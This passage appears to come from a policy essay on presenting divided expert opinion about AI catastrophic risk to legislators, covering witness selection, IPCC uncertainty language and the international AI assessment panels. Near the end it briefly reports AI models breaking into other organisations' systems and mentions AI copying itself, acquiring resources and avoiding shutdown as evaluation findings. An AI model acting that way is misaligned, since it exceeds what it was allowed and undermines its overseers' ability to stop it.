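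Two other remedies did help. Having participants read a short explanation of false balance beforehand reduced the damage on most measures. Letting a supporter answer the denier had at least twice as large an effect in both experiments that tested both remedies. Legislators questioning witnesses may behave differently from students watching a video, but these results suggest that giving witnesses time to reply to each other is better than adding more witnesses to the larger side. A chair should be careful about warning people of false balance, though, because if the experts really are divided, the warning could make people dismiss a legitimate opponent.

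A committee could instead allocate seats by expertise, with one witness each for machine learning, alignment, computer security, biology and so on. Each could testify about the part of the danger they understand, which would avoid pairings like Jones's centre-forward and opera critic. But specialists in the same field also disagree, so choosing a single alignment researcher would in effect determine what the committee hears about alignment. Whoever picks the witness would have more influence than under a format that openly seats two sides.

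The third option is to give each side equal seats and state how expert opinion is distributed. Koehler's results suggest that equal seats do little harm when experts are divided, and Imundo's suggest that a clear statement can undo much of the harm when they aren't. Committees could combine this with allocating seats by expertise. On whether AI agents can escape containment, for example, the chair could read out what surveys of the field found and how many people answered, and the committee could then hear two security specialists who disagree. If no survey covers the question, the chair should say so. This takes more hearings than a single debate between famous experts, but the witnesses could at least test each other's claims.

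### The minority that may be right

The most serious objection to proportional seating is that it could exclude a minority that turns out to be right. If a tenth of a field holds a view, a committee that picks four witnesses at random has a 66% chance of picking none who hold it. AI's history supports the objection. A proportional panel would have given the alignment community few seats in the years before Hinton and Bengio took up many of its concerns. Their change of mind doesn't prove the community right, but a committee that had never heard its arguments would have been badly prepared for today's debate.

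A dissenter can also be more informative than another member of the majority. Suppose three equally reliable witnesses come from one school of thought, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for correlated experts, they are worth 1.5 independent witnesses. Adding a fourth from the same school raises this to 1.6, while adding one whose errors are unrelated to theirs raises it to about 2.3. A committee that wants to learn as much as possible should therefore give a competent minority more seats than its share of the field, and tell the public that it has done so.

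The objection doesn't entitle every minority view to a place at a hearing. A viewer once complained to the BBC that the physicist Brian Cox had called astrology rubbish on air without anyone offering an alternative opinion. Jones distinguishes sceptics, who will change their minds given the right evidence, from denialists, who won't. A clerk could apply this test before a hearing on AI by asking every proposed witness, alarmed or dismissive, to name a finding that would change their view. Those who can't name one have a weaker claim to testify, however many of their colleagues agree with them.

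## How scientific advisers should report a divided field

Even after hearing good witnesses, a committee needs someone to summarize in a page or two where the field stands. Climate scientists have had the most practice at this. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has 195 member governments, recruits scientists to assess the research every six or seven years. Governments have since commissioned two international assessments of AI, where experts face the same problem with less evidence and wider disagreement.

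### The climate panel's two scales

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales for describing uncertainty. The first measures *confidence*. Report authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into one of five levels, from very low to very high. The second measures *likelihood* and assigns probability ranges to ordinary words.

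| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Keeping the scales apart prevents the common mistake of confusing a 50% probability with ignorance. Everybody agrees, on excellent evidence, that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but someone might also say 50% because they have no idea. The guidance tells authors not to use "about as likely as not" for ignorance. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report only that and give no level of confidence. "Limited evidence, low agreement" would be a fair label for loss of control. It is more useful than "experts disagree" because a minister can see from it that neither side has much evidence, but it doesn't show how many experts are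 on each side.

The likelihood scale would work badly for AI. "Unlikely" covers everything from 0% to 33%, so Huang and Hinton could both accept the statement "AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity", and an official who read it would think they agreed.

The IPCC (2013) also tells its authors to identify "disparate views" that have significant scientific or technical support, and the arguments for them. After accepting a report, it publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies on its website. Under IPCC (2024) rules, review editors must ensure that an annex describes any significant scientific differences that remain. None of these rules requires names or numbers, and the authors judge which views have enough support to mention.

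Governments give final approval to the summary for policymakers, the part that most officials read. According to an IPCC factsheet (2024), they approve it line by line in consultation with the scientists, who ensure that changes stay consistent with the full report. Governments "accept" the full report without going through each line. A government that has agreed to every sentence of a summary will find it hard to reject that summary later.

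It can also bargain over those sentences. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that delegates spent a week arguing over the summary of the sixth assessment, and that major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened its message. Mach, Freeman and colleagues compared drafts with approved texts and found that government review generally made summaries longer, by 17% or more. But in 2014, governments removed charts grouping countries' emissions by income from one summary because they couldn't agree on them.

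Line-by-line approval by governments would be riskier for AI than for climate science. The IPCC works by consensus, and American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose AI models, so under the same system either government could hold up a sentence about its own industry. Neither of the AI assessments uses line-by-line approval.

### Words, numbers and trust

The IPCC's probability terms also fail to convey what its authors mean. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, asked 223 people at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and give the range of probability they thought the authors intended. Of the 65 people who saw only the sentences, two gave a range for "very likely" that fell entirely within the panel's official range. Another 67 could open the official table with a click, and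 four of them gave a range within the official one. Most of the others gave ranges that overlapped it, but readers tended to interpret every term as closer to 50% than the panel intended.

For AI, the most relevant term is "very unlikely", which officially means less than 10%. Of the 67 people with access to the table, 35 gave a range that was entirely above 10%. An adviser who called a 2% risk "very unlikely" might leave half their readers thinking it was several times larger. One of the three sentences containing this term had an awkward double negative, but Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

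Printing the numbers beside the words helps. Budescu later ran a similar experiment in 24 countries, and his university, Fordham, reports that adding the numbers doubled the share of readers who understood the most extreme terms as the authors intended. If that share was small to begin with, most readers can still misunderstand the terms, so a briefing should probably lead with the number and treat the word as optional. Under the IPCC's own guidance, a numerical range is preferable to a likelihood term when authors have enough information to give one.

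Expressing probabilities in words causes a different error when a reader hears from several advisers. In 2022 Robert Mislavsky and Celia Gaertig published eight studies with more than 7,000 participants. When two advisers each gave an event a 60% chance, people tended to average the forecasts and stay near 60%. When both advisers called the event "likely", people were more inclined to conclude that it was very likely. Similarly, two forecasts of "unlikely" could lead people to conclude that an event was very unlikely.

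Agreement among advisers would justify more certainty if each had separate evidence, but AI experts mostly share theirs. A minister who hears "unlikely" from five of them in a week may end up much more reassured than any of the five intended. This error is the opposite of the one Budescu found, but the two may not cancel out.

Advisers sometimes avoid numbers for fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust in them. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and two colleagues tested whether it does in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range around a figure, such as the unemployment rate, lowered trust in the figure and its source only slightly, if at all. Saying in words that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more.

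That is encouraging, but their participants read about a single source's uncertainty over something measurable. Zhu, Shou and colleagues found that bloggers who contradicted each other lost more credibility than bloggers who were vague but agreed. An adviser who honestly reports a split may therefore lose more trust than one who reports a range. Merging the two camps into one range would avoid that loss but would hide the disagreement.

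### What consensus leaves out

In 2007 the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in *Science* that the IPCC's search for consensus was hiding the most extreme outcomes. Their main example was sea level. In 2001 the panel had projected a rise of 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. Its 2007 report gave a range of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, which excluded rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because the panel couldn't agree on how to model them. The report mentioned the omission and warned that larger rises were possible, but anyone who saw only the headline range would have missed the warning and could have taken the lower figures as good news.

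Oppenheimer and his colleagues thought governments already largely understood that climate scientists agreed on the basics, and would gain more from a full account of the uncertainty. The 2010 guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues partly reflects this view. They warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that report authors write down their own assessments before the discussion starts. They also ask for information about unlikely outcomes with severe effects. In 2021 the IPCC reported that a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions, and labelled this low confidence.

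A panel on AI risk that insisted on an agreed range might put the probability of catastrophe this century at 1% to 10%. That range would exclude LeCun's lower estimate and the higher estimate of the typical guest at February's summit on existential risk. Those omissions matter most to a government deciding how much to spend on a precaution, because the extreme estimates are the ones that would change its decision.

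### The International AI Safety Report

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, with Bengio as chair and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. Subject specialists reviewed early drafts. A fuller draft went to an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior advisers, companies and civil-society bodies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta sent comments. The writers kept full discretion over the text, and Bengio is ultimately responsible for it. According to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual involved, including its chair, so readers can't attribute a particular judgement to anyone.

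The contributors hold more varied views than Bengio's role might suggest. Narayanan was a senior adviser and Kapoor was in the writing group, though both think extinction probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. But LeCun, Jordan and Andrew Ng are not among the named writers, senior advisers or individual reviewers. They may have declined or been too busy. The secretariat came from the British government's AI Security Institute and from Mila, Bengio's institute in Quebec. That gives a sceptic another reason to ask how the team chose its contributors.

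On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues write that some experts "consider such scenarios implausible", while others see them as "sufficiently likely that they merit attention" because they could be so severe. They explain the split well, tracing it to capabilities, propensities and deployment, but do not say how many experts are in each camp. The chapter cites six works for the view that human extinction is plausible and four for the view that such catastrophic outcomes are implausible, but the number of citations does not show how expert opinion is divided.

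The two camps also overlap. A person could think loss of control implausible, give it a 1% probability, and still believe it merits attention. One of the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration held nearly that position. The chapter defines one group by its estimate and the other partly by its priorities, which makes it hard, even in principle, to count how many experts belong to each.

The writers could have quoted figures from the 2023 survey of AI authors. They might reasonably reply that the survey had a low response rate and that a scientific assessment should weigh evidence, not opinions, but they had already chosen to describe opinion. A reader who learns only that "some" think one thing and "others" another must guess at the proportions, and may well guess half and half.

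### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. The panel (2026) describes its mandate as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements", which is more than most assessments set out to do. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026.

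The panel has so far reported its consensus better than its disagreements. A disclaimer says that members need not endorse every point and that they affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings. "Unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous". Readers can't tell which sentences divided the members, or whether 39 of them supported a given sentence or only 25. The executive summary says that poor risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" but doesn't say how many members, or how many researchers, think that likely.

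The report ends with a list of areas where the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions. One is productivity, where the panel explains that forecasts differ because economists make different assumptions about adoption and new kinds of work. The list doesn't include loss of control, on which experts are at least as divided, though the panel presents the entries only as examples.

This vagueness lets others decide what the panel agreed on. In the press release from the United Nations (2026), Ressa said that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high. She was giving her own view, but a hurried reader could mistake it for a finding of the panel. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a commentary, praised the experts for reaching "a high degree of scientific consensus" on core issues. They may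 have reached that consensus, but nobody outside the panel can check.

The sharpest criticism concerns the panel's independence. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, notes that four of the 40 experts have their main jobs at big American technology firms, although governments widely agreed during the negotiations that the panel needed protection from such companies. Oweke negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, which wanted governments to have more say over the panel than they got. One of the panel's two Chinese members founded Alibaba Cloud. Fudan University also points out that the panel's donors are three rich countries (Germany, Japan and Spain) and a foundation, the Omidyar Network.

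Four company employees on a panel of 40 could not outvote the rest, but they might still soften a text that the panel writes by consensus. If the panel recorded votes, readers could see whether those four voted differently from everyone else.

The two AI assessments are not independent either. Bengio leads one and helps lead the other, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir also contributed to both, and the UN report cites the earlier assessment for several claims. An official who finds the same warning in both should give it somewhat more weight than a single opinion, but much less than two independent ones.

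The UN panel can still improve its reporting before its first full report, due in 2027. Its leaders could decide to publish a count for every contested finding, and they wouldn't need any government's permission. Oweke explains that governments couldn't agree on detailed rules, so the resolution that founded the panel left its leaders to write their own.

### Votes, dissents and distributions

Economists already do something similar. The University of Chicago's business school regularly sends a statement about economic policy to a panel of prominent economists. Each chooses an answer from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", rates their confidence from 1 to 10, and can add a comment. The school publishes every answer under the economist's name. Koehler took the percentages for his experiment on false balance from this panel.

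The school also publishes results weighted by confidence, which can differ a lot from the raw votes. If three members agree with a confidence of 3 and one disagrees with a confidence of 9, the raw vote is 75% in favour and the weighted vote is a tie. Most of the experts in Roger Cooke's studies were poorly calibrated, so self-rated confidence is a doubtful weight and the raw votes are the safer summary.

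Named votes let anyone check an expert's interests, see whether they have changed their mind, and ask them why. But they also expose experts to pressure. An employee of an AI company might not want to vote "strongly agree" on a statement that its products endanger humanity, and a safety researcher might not want colleagues to see them disagree with it. The economists on the Chicago panel come from a handful of elite American universities, so their votes don't represent the whole profession. For AI, it is probably best to combine named votes from the members of an official panel, who have accepted a public role, with an anonymous survey of the wider field.

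A vote shows that somebody dissents but leaves little room for the dissenters' reasons. Judges deal with this by signing minority opinions, and scientific committees occasionally do the same. In 2002 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that lighter, smaller cars, which manufacturers had built partly to meet fuel-economy rules, had probably caused 1,300 to 2,600 additional deaths on American roads in 1993. Two members, David Greene and Maryann Keller, argued that the evidence was too weak for that conclusion, and the committee named them in the report and printed their dissent as an appendix. A legislator could read both arguments and see that the dissenters were a minority.

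A well-written signed dissent can attract more attention than the findings of everyone else. Opponents of a policy will quote the dissent from the appendix and leave out the count of members on each side. Advisers should put that count in the same sentence as the finding, so that it is harder to omit. If dissent needed only one signature, a lobby could also try to get a sympathetic member appointed. Requiring two or three signatures would make that more difficult, but it would also silence a lone dissenter who was right.

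Forecasting panels offer a third model, in which the organisers publish the spread of answers together with the reasons people gave. Murphy and colleagues designed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to find out what people believe and why. In Wave 9, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress would raise the risk by leaving less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster could grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first. This reason for the disagreement is more useful to a minister than either side's number, because officials can then examine how quickly their own government could act after a warning.

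### What a good report of the split contains

These examples suggest seven things that an adviser should put in any account of a divided field.

| Part | What to write |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | The outcome, its size, its cause and the deadline |
| Population | Who answered, how the organisers chose them, and how many declined |
| Distribution | The median and the spread, or the number on each side |
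| Reasons | The assumption on which the two sides part company |
| Evidence | What finding would move each side, and how far |
| Interests | Who employs or funds the people asked and the people asking |
| Date | When they answered, and what has happened since |

The most important part of an adviser's report is the exact claim that the experts were judging. Experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The median expert in Wave 9 gave AI catastrophe a 0.3% chance by the same year. The first panel was using a far lower threshold for catastrophe, so the two panels probably disagree less than these figures suggest.

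Reasons are harder to summarise fairly. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks experts' arguments into numbered premises and labels each as a fact, a forecast or a claim about causes. One of LeCun's arguments that catastrophic risks are manageable has four premises: people will have AI assistants at least as clever as any AI that tries to manipulate them; those assistants will block the attempts, as spam filters block spam; every technological breakthrough in history has led to countermeasures; and advances in AI spread through the industry too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

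Setting out the argument this way gives an official something to investigate. Analysts can measure how far the second-best developer trails the best. The historical premise is weaker than it looks, because a countermeasure helps only if people survive the first attack with the means to build one. An adviser should set out Christiano's feedback loop in the same way, and ask both men whether the summary is fair before sending it to the minister.

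Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) is typically vague when it says that the chances of "p(doom)", slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, "really depend on who you ask". It then lists figures from famous people, ranging from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to LeCun's remark that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. It also quotes Hinton calling such numbers a "wild guess". None of this is false, but the sentence about who you ask would be equally true of an evenly split field and of one with a single eccentric dissenter.

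With the figures from Wave 9, an adviser could write this instead:

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. The median answer was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The median for 2100 was 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, and 2% if it is then only a capable assistant. Forecasters disagreed mainly about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act in time. The Institute chose its experts for their standing, not at random, and some work for AI companies. The panel answered before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. In a separate study in 2023, the median sceptic said they would raise their estimate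 of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. One worried participant would lower theirs from 23% to 19% if evaluators did not find this by the end of 2030.

The paragraph gives medians but omits the number of experts who answered the catastrophe question and the spread of their answers, because the Institute's published summary of the wave includes neither. The spread matters more, because the median could be 5% even if the experts were split into two opposed camps. An adviser should ask the Institute for the range that contains the middle half of the answers before sending the paragraph to a minister.

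It is also about ten times too long for a headline. If there is room for only one sentence, that sentence must include the claim, the population surveyed, the date and the figure: "In mid-2026, the median expert on one large panel put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 5%." A second sentence should give the figures for slow progress (2%) and rapid progress (10%), so that the minister knows to watch the pace of AI development.
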